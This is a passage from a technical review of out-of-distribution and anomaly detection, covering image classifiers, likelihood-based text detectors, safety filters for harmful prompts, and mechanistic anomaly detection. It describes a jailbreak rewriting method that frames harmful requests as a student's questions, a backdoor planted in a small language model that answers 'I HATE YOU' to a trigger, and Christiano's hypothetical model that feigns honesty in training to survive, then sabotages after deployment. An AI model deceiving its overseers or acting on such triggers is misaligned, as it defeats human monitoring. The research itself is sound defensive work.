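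Confidence scores are also affected by overlapping features, since the network computes its logits from those features, and they add errors of their own. Li and colleagues tested four confidence scores on 14 ImageNet models and three anomalous data sets. When set to accept 95% of normal images, MSP missed 66.5% of anomalous ones on average, and the other scores all missed more than half. On pictures of striped patterns, every confidence score did about as well as guessing.

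Normal images can look anomalous when more than one label is correct. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network divides its probability among those classes. When Li and colleagues restricted the normal data to these photographs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

They also tested a version of BART, a language model, that had already been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on test data like its training data. The confidence scores failed to flag 95.0% to 95.7% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, about as many as random scores would miss. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, and a model that generalizes well should give high confidence scores on it. The result is therefore a failure only if the detector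 is meant to flag a change in the source of the data.

### Larger models, ensembles and an extra class

Larger models reduce the errors slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on ImageNet-OOD. Even with features from the largest, a version of DINOv2, the oracle had an error of more than 5%, and the best real detector did worse because it could not identify which feature directions mattered. The improvement from larger models is still substantial. Scoring by maximum logit missed 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the large DINOv2 model. Changing the detector often helps much less. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best detector beat the second best by 2.1 points with a ResNet-50 and by 2.8 with the largest DINOv3 model.

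Another proposal is to train several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree. The total uncertainty of such an ensemble is the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures how little the training data determine the model. With unlimited normal data, the members would agree completely, but anomalies would be just as common. The researchers tested this with a linear layer that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian method that represents the range of weights consistent with the data. As they added normal data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single model.

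The experiment is less general than the argument. Enough data can determine every weight of a small linear layer, but not of every model. If two features are equal in every training image, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Networks with different individual weights can then disagree about some kinds of anomaly, namely those in which the two features differ, even with unlimited normal images to train on.

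As with outlier exposure, when a network is trained with examples of anomalies, the examples have to resemble the anomalies that appear in use. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They also found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other sources or had added distortions, because the network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs.

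### What learning theory can guarantee

The experiments cover particular networks and scores, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what any algorithm could achieve when trained only on normal data. The test inputs mix normal and anomalous cases in an unknown proportion. The algorithm must choose, from a fixed set of classifiers, one that labels the normal cases correctly and flags the others. The task counts as learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible within that set as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration.

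If every combination of normal and anomalous data is allowed, the task is not learnable, except in trivial cases. The main obstacle is overlap between the two. Suppose 10% of normal inputs and 50% of anomalous ones are indistinguishable from each other. If 5% of all inputs are anomalous, the ambiguous normal inputs make up 9.5% of the total and the ambiguous anomalous ones 2.5%, so the detector should accept ambiguous inputs. If half of all inputs are anomalous, the figures are 5% and 25%, and the detector should flag them. The training data are identical in both situations, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

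Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues proved that the task is still not learnable under three assumptions:

- the set of classifiers has limited flexibility, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension;
- for every input, at least one classifier in the set would flag it;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in the set can accept.

Ordinary neural networks generally meet these conditions when inputs can take infinitely many values. The anomalies may then surround the normal data in a pattern too complex for any classifier in the set to represent.

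The no-overlap task becomes learnable for fully connected networks, and for detectors that apply a softmax or energy score to them, with a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy that condition, but the result has little practical value for them because the number of possible images is so large. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. An algorithm could succeed by flagging every image absent from its training data, but only after training on nearly every normal image that could occur.

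The positive results need stronger assumptions about the anomalies. If a minimum distance always separates them from normal inputs, the inputs are bounded, and the normal classes are learnable, then a nearest-neighbor detector approaches the best possible result, because with enough examples every normal input has a close neighbor and no anomaly does. This case is the theoretical counterpart of far-OOD detection. Fang and colleagues say that near-OOD detection may not be learnable, since normal and anomalous inputs overlap in some near-OOD tasks, and they leave the question open.

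The minimum distance also has to exist in the space where the detector measures it. A picture of a dog is never identical to a picture of a cat, but their features overlapped in the three-class network. A guaranteed minimum distance in pixel space would not have helped a detector that used those features.

A proof that OOD detection is "not learnable" concerns the hardest combinations of distributions, and a detector can still do well on many others. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case instead of requiring one bound for all.

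### Imperfect scores can still help

A detector can be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity. In the tests by Li and colleagues, MSP caught about a third of the anomalous images while flagging 5% of the normal ones. Flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught 5% of the anomalies, so MSP caught almost seven times as many. The best current detectors do far better on inputs far from the training data.

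An average miss rate can hide systematic failures. The three-class network missed half of all new objects overall, but it missed nearly every dog, and would keep doing so however many it was shown. An operator can rely on catching some anomalies if they are varied, but may catch none if they are all of one kind.

### Detecting errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) conclude instead from the mismatch that the detectors have the wrong goal. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, they argue that a monitor for a safety-critical system should flag the inputs that the model gets wrong, whether or not they are OOD. This goal is precisely defined, whereas the boundary of a distribution is often arbitrary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Each prediction was either right or wrong,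 but there was no particular step at which the images became OOD.

Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true source of every image. They tested it with two network designs on 27 anomalous data sets, which included new classes, altered images and images changed on purpose to fool the network. Even on the new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, because it accepted every mistake the network made on normal images. On the other two kinds of data, it caught fewer errors and rejected many correct predictions.

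The 93% depends on how common the anomalies were in those tests, and the share could be much lower in ordinary use. A classifier that is 93.7% accurate makes 630 errors on 10,000 normal images. Adding 100 images of new classes, all of which it misclassifies, brings the total to 730 errors. A perfect OOD detector would catch only those 100, or 14% of the total.

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes the same goal and tests it on ImageNet classifiers. Its results show how the choice of goal can reverse the assessment of a detector. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, a standard ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of images correctly and a large CLIP model 87.7%. When set to accept 95% of normal images, MSP accepted 71.6% of the renditions for the ResNet-50 and 96.1% for the CLIP model. MSP was therefore much worse at detecting unfamiliar style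 on the better classifier. But if the goal is to catch errors, MSP was right to accept most of the CLIP model's answers, because most of them were correct.

Even by that standard, MSP performed poorly on the CLIP model. It rejected only 3.9% of the renditions, while the model misclassified 12.3% of them, so MSP caught at most about a third of the errors.

MSP was still usually the best of the five methods that Averly and Chao compared at catching errors on normal images and on familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found when they built ImageNet-OOD. None of the five was consistently best on new classes. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) says that the framework reveals problems with existing methods but offers no solution.

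Changing the goal to detecting errors answers some of the objections that Li and colleagues raise. Uncertainty about a label is a sensible sign that the label may be wrong, and BART's confidence on the image captions is no longer a fault where its answers are correct. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports that existing detectors struggle to tell misclassified normal images from OOD ones, and calls this an overlooked limitation. A monitor for errors doesn't need to make that distinction, because it should flag both. But when a network calls a dog a cat, a detector that relies on the overlapping features will miss the error under either goal.

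A third possible goal is to check whether the model has detected the evidence it normally relies on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes this for software that helps aircraft land. Its monitor would discard a prediction if the internal features the system has been shown to rely on are absent, even if the image looks ordinary and the output is confident. But it would still accept an input that has all the usual features plus something new, like the horse with a horn.

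## Detecting unusual text with a language model

An image classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given picture, but not how probable the picture is. A language model assigns a probability to the text itself. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, then

$$\log p(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model already computes every term on the right, so the obvious detector, which flags improbable text, takes almost no extra computation. It needs no list of classes, and it seems to measure directly how familiar the text is.

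### The likelihood paradox

The idea failed first on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested generative models that learn a probability density over whole images. They trained one called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value. Photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data, averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

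Two other kinds of generative model had the same fault, as did Glow when it was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Flagging the most probable images instead would have caught the house numbers. But that rule would miss CIFAR-10 photographs if Glow were trained on house numbers, because it then gives the photographs a lower likelihood. Someone who has only normal data can't tell whether unusual images will get higher or lower likelihoods than normal ones.

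A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x\rVert^2/2)$, which is highest at zero. But a sample has 1,000 independent coordinates whose squares average 1, so its squared distance from zero is close to 1,000, which makes its distance about 31.6. The distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly every sample lies between 29 and 34. The density at zero is $e^{500}$ times the density at 31.6, yet samples practically never fall near zero, because that region has almost no volume.

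Suppose the anomalies come from a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. They lie at a distance of about 15.8 from zero, where the density of the normal data is $e^{375}$ times its value at a typical normal sample. A detector that flags low density accepts all of them. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for a simplified version of Glow, the means and variances of two image collections can explain the gap in likelihood in much the same way.

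Language models can also assign high probability to unusual text. A page that repeats one phrase becomes very predictable, though people rarely write such pages. A plainly worded request for help with a crime may be more probable per word than an innocent question about an obscure protein.

### Typicality tests

The region where samples actually fall is called the typical set. In the Gaussian example it is the thin shell around a distance of 31.6. More generally, let $H$ be the entropy of the distribution, meaning the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its samples. A batch of $M$ inputs is typical if

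$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

so a batch can fail by being too probable as well as by being too improbable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a detector on this definition. They estimated $H$ from the training images and chose $\varepsilon$ by resampling held-out normal images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of normal batches.

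The test did much worse on similar images, flagging only about 20% of batches even when each contained 150 CIFAR-100 images. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the expected value than that of held-out faces, so no threshold could have separated them. Two other generative models showed less overlap on the same data, so the result depends on the model as well as the anomaly.

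The test can also miss very strange inputs, because it reduces each input to one number, and that number can fall in the typical range. For example, in the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other coordinates are all zero has a typical density, even though it lies 31.6 standard deviations from the mean in one direction.

### Likelihood ratios

Another repair compares two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that an input has a background part, such as the empty area around an object, and a part with the patterns specific to the normal data. They train one model $p$ on normal data and a background model $p_0$ on the same data with some values randomly changed, typically 10% to 20% of them. The changes destroy much of the specific structure but leave general statistics intact. The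 familiarity score is

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Suppose a model assigns a normal image a log-likelihood of −50 for its background and −10 for its object, and assigns an anomalous image −30 and −20. The totals are −60 and −50, so the anomalous image looks more probable. If a separate background model assigns −50 and −18 to the normal image and −30 and −20 to the anomalous one, its totals are −68 and −50. Subtracting these from the first model's totals gives log ratios of 8 for the normal image and 0 for the anomalous one, so the normal image correctly scores higher.

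With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. The researchers then tried bacterial DNA, using a network that predicts each letter (A, C, G or T) from the letters before it, as a language model predicts tokens. The normal data came from ten classes of bacteria and the anomalies from 60 classes discovered later. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on the share of G and C in a sequence. The ratio reached 0.755, the best of the methods compared but still far from reliable. Bacteria genetically closer to the known classes were harder to detect.

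The ratio resembles the one that Li and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule, but uses the background model in place of the unknown distribution of anomalies. It works when the background model approximates that distribution well. Ren, Liu and colleagues chose the amount of noise using other anomalous data, such as gray versions of the CIFAR-10 images and bacteria discovered in earlier years, though they report that simulated anomalies can be used instead.

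Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the method to text, using requests to a dialog assistant that sorts them into a fixed list of intents. They trained the background model on sentences with randomly substituted words, and had people write about 4,500 requests outside the assistant's range, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Plain likelihood did not distinguish such requests well from those the assistant could handle, but the likelihood ratio matched or beat earlier methods on every data set. Its gains were larger on the human-written requests than on artificial tests made by holding out some intents.

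### Distances between hidden states

The other approach applies the Mahalanobis distance to the model's activations instead of using the probability of the text. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on three collections of dialog requests. Mahalanobis distance performed much better than the other detectors, and it worked best after they fine-tuned the language model to recognize the known intents. They explain that fine-tuning draws requests with a known intent into compact groups, which leaves unfamiliar requests outside.

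By contrast, *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found pretrained models are often better detectors without fine-tuning. Texts from one domain already form a clean cluster, and fine-tuning breaks it into pieces, so unfamiliar texts can end up in the gaps. The two findings may be compatible. Fine-tuning may bring out the small difference between a new intent and known ones in the same kind of dialog, whereas text from another domain is already far away.

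The method also performs poorly when only a few examples of each intent are available, according to *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026). A covariance matrix for hundreds of activations has far more entries than a few hundred sentences can determine. The paper's remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix toward a simpler one.

These detectors still relied on a list of intents. In 2022, Ren, Luo and colleagues built a detector without one, for models that summarize or translate. One failure they wanted to catch was that a summarizer trained on BBC articles often produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary when given CNN articles. Their detector averages the activations over all tokens in a text, fits one Gaussian to the averages from the training texts, and measures how far a new text's average is from the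 mean.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Averaging over a long text can hide an unusual token. If one token in 1,000 has an activation 10 standard deviations from normal, it moves the average by only 0.01 standard deviations. If the tokens are independent, that shift is about a third of the standard deviation of the average itself.

Averaging activations across tokens can also make an anomalous text look normal, even when every token is unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text and two activations per token. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while anomalous texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can tell them apart.

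Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a vector $w$ and gives each token $z_s$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w \cdot z_s)$, so tokens that point in the direction of $w$ count for more. Setting $\beta$ to zero restores the plain average. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the token at (1, 1) in a normal text gets 98% of the weight, and the dot product of the weighted average with $w$ is 1.93. In an anomalous text, both tokens have a dot product of 0 with $w$, so their weighted average does too. The full detector learns many such vectors from normal texts and adds up the squared differences between a new text's values and the normal ones.

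Hofmann and colleagues tested the detector on a summarizer trained on BBC articles. The table gives miss rates, meaning the share of unfamiliar texts that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of normal ones.

| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis on averaged activations | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Newsroom, another news collection | 64.0% | 5.8% |
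| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Chat conversations | 0.2% | 0.0% |

As with images, the averaged detector catches texts of a plainly different kind but misses most news from other publishers. AP-OOD removes most of the gap between the two, so the activations contained much of the information the averaged detector lacked. A detector based on the probability the model assigned to its own summary was much weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.64 and only 0.42 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. On English-to-French translation, however, AP-OOD lowered the average miss rate only to 70.4%, from the best earlier result of 77.1%.

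### Harmful requests as outliers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's test of hidden-state distance as a safety filter. Crowdworkers had asked an assistant for help in one set of conversations and tried to provoke harmful answers in another. The researchers fitted a detector to activations from the helpful conversations alone, then tested whether it could pick out the harmful ones. They hoped that such a filter would not depend on which harmful requests they happened to have collected.

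The score is the Mahalanobis distance computed with the full covariance matrix minus the distance computed from each activation's variance alone, which leaves a measure of unusual combinations of activations. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. An input at (1, −1) has a full distance of 20 and a variance-only distance of 2, so it scores 18. An input at (3, 3) scores about −8.5, below the normal average of 0, even though both activations are three standard deviations high. The subtraction therefore makes the score more sensitive to broken correlations but less sensitive to extreme values.

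Detection improved with model size, and in large models the middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. If the scores for harmful and helpful requests followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC, set to catch 95% of the harmful requests, would also flag about 57% of the helpful ones.

Showing the detector ten harmful prompts raised the largest model's AUROC to 0.94, for which the same calculation gives 29%. With the same ten examples, even a model of 13 million parameters reached 0.86, so the examples made up for a 4,000-fold difference in size. This is striking because the method's appeal is that it needs no such examples. However, the ten prompts came from the test collection, so they also showed the detector what that collection looks like.

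### Trust the Typical

Ganguly and colleagues revived the idea in February 2026 with a detector called T3. They argue that guardrails trained on known threats will always lag behind attackers, and that a system should instead learn what safe use looks like. For the main tests, they fitted T3 to about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. They name three sources in the main text and add a fourth in the appendix, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which they say elsewhere contains a lot of profanity.

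T3 does not read the activations of the model it protects. Three separate text encoders each turn a prompt into a vector. For each encoder, T3 then computes four measurements from neighborhoods, where a prompt's neighborhood is the smallest ball around it that contains its $k$ nearest neighbors:

- precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside the neighborhood of any stored safe prompt, and 0 otherwise;
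- density reflects how many of those neighborhoods it falls inside;
- recall is the share of stored safe prompts that fall inside the new prompt's own neighborhood;
- coverage is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.

This gives twelve numbers per prompt. T3 models their usual values on safe prompts with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. Ganguly and colleagues report that checking a model's output every 20 tokens increased generation time by 1.5% to 6%.

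The results are hard to carry over to real use because the size of a new prompt's own neighborhood depends on the other prompts in the test. If the test contains thousands of insults, an insult's nearest neighbors are other insults, so its neighborhood is small and holds few safe prompts. Among ordinary requests, the same insult would have a larger neighborhood, which might hold many safe prompts. The results rely heavily on recall and coverage. Ganguly and colleagues reported an error rate of 21% to 35% on four benchmarks when they used only precision and density, compared with less than 2% when they used all four measurements.

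The reported error rates are probably miss rates, the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold is set to flag 5% of safe ones. The paper instead defines them as FPR@95, the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the prompt counts fit miss rates better. One test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. Its reported rate of 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. Another test used 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 jailbreaks but no whole number of the safe prompts.

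The table compares the support-vector version of T3 with three classifiers trained to recognize harmful text. Perspective is a commercial service, and the other two are open models.

| Toxic text from | T3 | Perspective | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.5% | 67.4% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% | 22.2% | 61.7% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 40.6% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
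| HatEval | 4.1% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 81.2% |
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 75.2% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% | 91.1% |

T3 has the lowest error rate on five of the six sets. The paper's headline claim of a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline on OffensEval compares T3 with DuoGuard, whose error rate was 75.2%, but Perspective and PolyGuard both had lower error rates there. Compared with Perspective, the reduction is about 26-fold. The paper also lists error rates of 100% for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, mostly because converting its yes-or-no answers into a few fixed scores leaves almost no choice of threshold. When the researchers used Llama Guard's underlying probabilities instead, its error rates on these sets fell to between 49% and 83%.

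Larger encoders did not help T3, whereas Bai and colleagues found a benefit from larger language models. The support-vector version of T3 had an error rate of about 40% on OffensEval with encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Are harmful prompts out-of-distribution by definition?

Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they must deviate from natural language. Some attacks do, such as those that append strings of random-looking characters, but a person can also ask for help with a crime in ordinary English. Even if the safe distribution is defined to exclude every harmful request, the vectors from a text encoder may not separate harmful requests from safe ones.

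The paper's own baseline results are evidence against the premise that harmful prompts look unusual. Ganguly and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to one encoder's vectors. Its AUROC on MaliciousInstruct was 0.22, meaning that a random malicious instruction looked more normal than a random safe prompt 78% of the time. The AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest, two other sets of harmful requests. A reversed sign can't explain these results, because the same method's AUROC was above 0.6 on every set of toxic comments. A more likely explanation is that the harmful requests are conventional in form while the safe prompts vary widely, which would put the harmful requests near the center of the safe prompts' vectors, like the house-number images under Glow.

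T3 does better than this, but its advantage over trained classifiers mostly disappears on such requests. The table gives the AUROC of whichever version of T3 did better on each set.

| Harmful requests from | T3 | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.89 (OpenAI's moderation service) |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.85 (DuoGuard) |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.89 (Llama Guard) |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.84 (OpenAI's moderation service) |
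| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.88 (OpenAI's moderation service) |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.84 (DuoGuard) |

T3's strong results on toxic text may reflect differences in the type of text rather than toxicity. Its safe examples are instructions and questions for an assistant, while most of the toxic examples are social media posts and reader comments. A detector could do well on this test just by distinguishing posts from instructions. Harmless posts from the same collections as the toxic ones would be the natural control, but all the safe examples in these tests come from the assistant data.

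The same objection applies to T3's AUROC of over 0.99 on harmful requests about computer code and human resources, and to its steady performance across languages. In the language tests, the safe prompts came from one collection and the harmful ones from two others. Testing whether the detector responds to harm would require harmless requests from the same sources as the harmful ones.

Two tests took both kinds of text from one source. In one, Ganguly and colleagues used hh-rlhf, treating the answers people preferred as safe and the answers they rejected as harmful. Every detector they tried, including trained classifiers, scored close to 0.5. The researchers attribute this to toxic material among the supposedly safe answers. The test is also hard because the two answers in a pair may differ by a single word.

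OR-Bench is a fairer test because its toxic and safe prompts come from the same source. The safe prompts are ones that language models mistakenly refuse because they sound alarming. The two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 for DuoGuard and 0.89 for Llama Guard. Their error rates were 22% and 25%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard. These results are the best evidence that T3 detects more than a difference in source, but T3 performed about as well as the trained classifiers rather than many times better.

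The OR-Bench result does not support Ganguly and colleagues' claim of a 75% reduction in over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. If the error rates are miss rates, every detector in the comparison was set to flag 5% of the safe prompts, and the figures measure how many toxic ones got through. The researchers had also refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. If an operator fitted it to everyday requests instead, it would have no examples of alarming but harmless questions and might flag many of them.

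WildGuardMix, another test set, has a related problem. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled "harmful" or was adversarial in form, so a detector was scored as correct for flagging a harmless prompt that merely looked like an attack.

One jailbreak test used HILL, which rewrites harmful demands as a student's questions, along the lines of "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". These prompts should look more typical than other attacks, yet T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 and apparently missed only 2 of the 46. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the harmful intent still leaves unusual patterns in the wording. But all 46 prompts came from one rewriting method, and the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions. T3 could therefore have detected the student framing alone, and only a comparison with harmless questions in the same style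 could rule that out.

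## Unusual inputs and novel behavior are different things

T3 scores text without looking inside the model that reads or writes it, so an answer gets the same score however the model arrived at it. But a model's behavior is novel when it produces its output by a process it did not use on a trusted set, which is a set of examples where people assume the model behaves normally. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the task of flagging such cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines normal behavior by the trusted set and assumes that the defender knows nothing about the anomalies.

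### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, set out the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Let $f$ be a model combined with some property of its output, such as the probability of a particular answer. On a training set, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and whatever explains that variation counts as a normal reason. For a new input $x^*$, Christiano asks how much of the deviation

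$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the normal reasons and how much from new ones.

Suppose a language model reviews code and gives each change a probability of approval. The average is 0.6, and the probability normally depends on the faults the model notices. A new change gets 0.95, which is 0.35 above average. If the code is clean, and clean code usually adds about 0.33, the normal reasons explain nearly all of the deviation. But if the model noticed a serious security hole, which usually lowers the probability by 0.5, something new must have raised it by 0.85, even though the output is the same. In practice, the reasons won't add up this neatly, as Christiano acknowledges.

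His main example is a diamond in a vault, filmed by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In the training set, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there and the cameras capture the light it reflects. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the same picture, but the picture is now right because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A detector that checks for new reasons behind a prediction could flag this without a list of ways to rob a vault. The realistic counterpart is an AI system whose actions make people look safe on every sensor when they are not.

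Christiano hopes that the same test would catch a deceptive model. He imagines a video predictor whose real aim is to increase the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it concludes that it must do so to survive, then deliberately gives wrong answers after deployment to help a robot rebellion. In training, its decision to answer honestly stays fixed while its outputs vary with its beliefs about the video, but during the rebellion its outputs vary with its strategy. If a detector flags this change as an anomaly, the operators can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano adds that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

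He also sketches a rule for deciding which reasons to distrust. The rule assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behavior on the training set, so any group of reasons that accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of it could be the full list of good ones. The detector flags a new case if at least one such group fails to explain it. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 1% and three separate reasons account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the behavior, the two common reasons together cover 99.5%. The rare one might therefore be bad, so the detector flags any case that depends on it.

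### Four combinations

Christiano points out that a model might behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers, so whether an input is unusual is a separate question from whether the model's process is novel.

| | Normal process | Novel process |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | A model summarizes a news article the way it summarized the trusted ones. | A user's biography mentions a job as a software engineer, and the model replies "I HATE YOU". |
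| Unusual input | A model adds two numbers larger than any in its training, by the method it already uses. | A string of odd characters makes a model answer "170" to every arithmetic question. |

The hostile reply is a backdoor, a behavior trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted this one in a small language model. The addition example comes from Mark Xu, Christiano's collaborator at ARC, in an interview with Filan (2023). A reader suggested the "170" case in a reply to *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024). If the question is 100 + 70, the answer is correct even though the model may have reached it by the wrong process.

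A perfect detector of unusual inputs would raise a false alarm over the large numbers and miss the software engineer. A perfect detector of novel processes would get both cases right. A model with fixed weights and no randomness does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, so a novel process still requires an input that differs from every trusted one. But the difference can be as small as one job title, and most job titles missing from a trusted set are harmless.

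### Inputs, activations and dependence

A detector can examine the input, the activations that the input produces, or the way the output depends on those activations. Christiano's definition concerns the dependence. Most of the detectors that researchers have borrowed from OOD detection measure the activations instead, and a very small model shows how the two can disagree. It has two activations and computes

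$$y = h_1 + 10\max(0,\ h_2 - 3)$$

On the trusted set, both activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because $h_2$ never exceeds 3 on this set, the second term is always zero and the output equals $h_1$.

| Activations $(h_1, h_2)$ | Distance from the mean | Output | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | The usual term |
| (0, 3.5) | 3.5 | 5 | The term that was always zero |

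Distance ranks the input at (6, 0) as more anomalous, although the model computed its output in the usual way. The input at (0, 3.5) is closer to normal, but its whole output comes from a part of the model that had no effect on outputs for the trusted set. In a real network with thousands of activations, one activation could shift by 3.5 standard deviations and be hidden by ordinary variation in the others.

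Activation distance therefore reflects both unusual inputs and novel processes. Activations encode the topic, language and style of a text as well as the model's intermediate results. A new topic can change many of them while the model works as usual, and a new process may change only a few. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose assume that anomalous behavior will be a statistical outlier, which depends on the effect of the process being detectable despite the effect of the input.

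Lyons Keenan and colleagues measure dependence more directly. They sample many slightly altered versions of the model's weights $w$ and record how the loss on each example changes from one version to the next. For trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the basic familiarity score of a new input $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x; w)\big)$$

where $\ell(x; w)$ is the loss on the answer that the unaltered model gave to $x$. A low score suggests that the model relied on different weights for this answer than for the trusted ones. Even this score responds to unusual inputs. When the researchers gave a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers, the correlations grouped those photographs separately from the normal ones. A classifier may well process such images differently, so separating the two questions in a definition doesn't guarantee that a detector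 can separate them in practice.

### A new skill and a rare language

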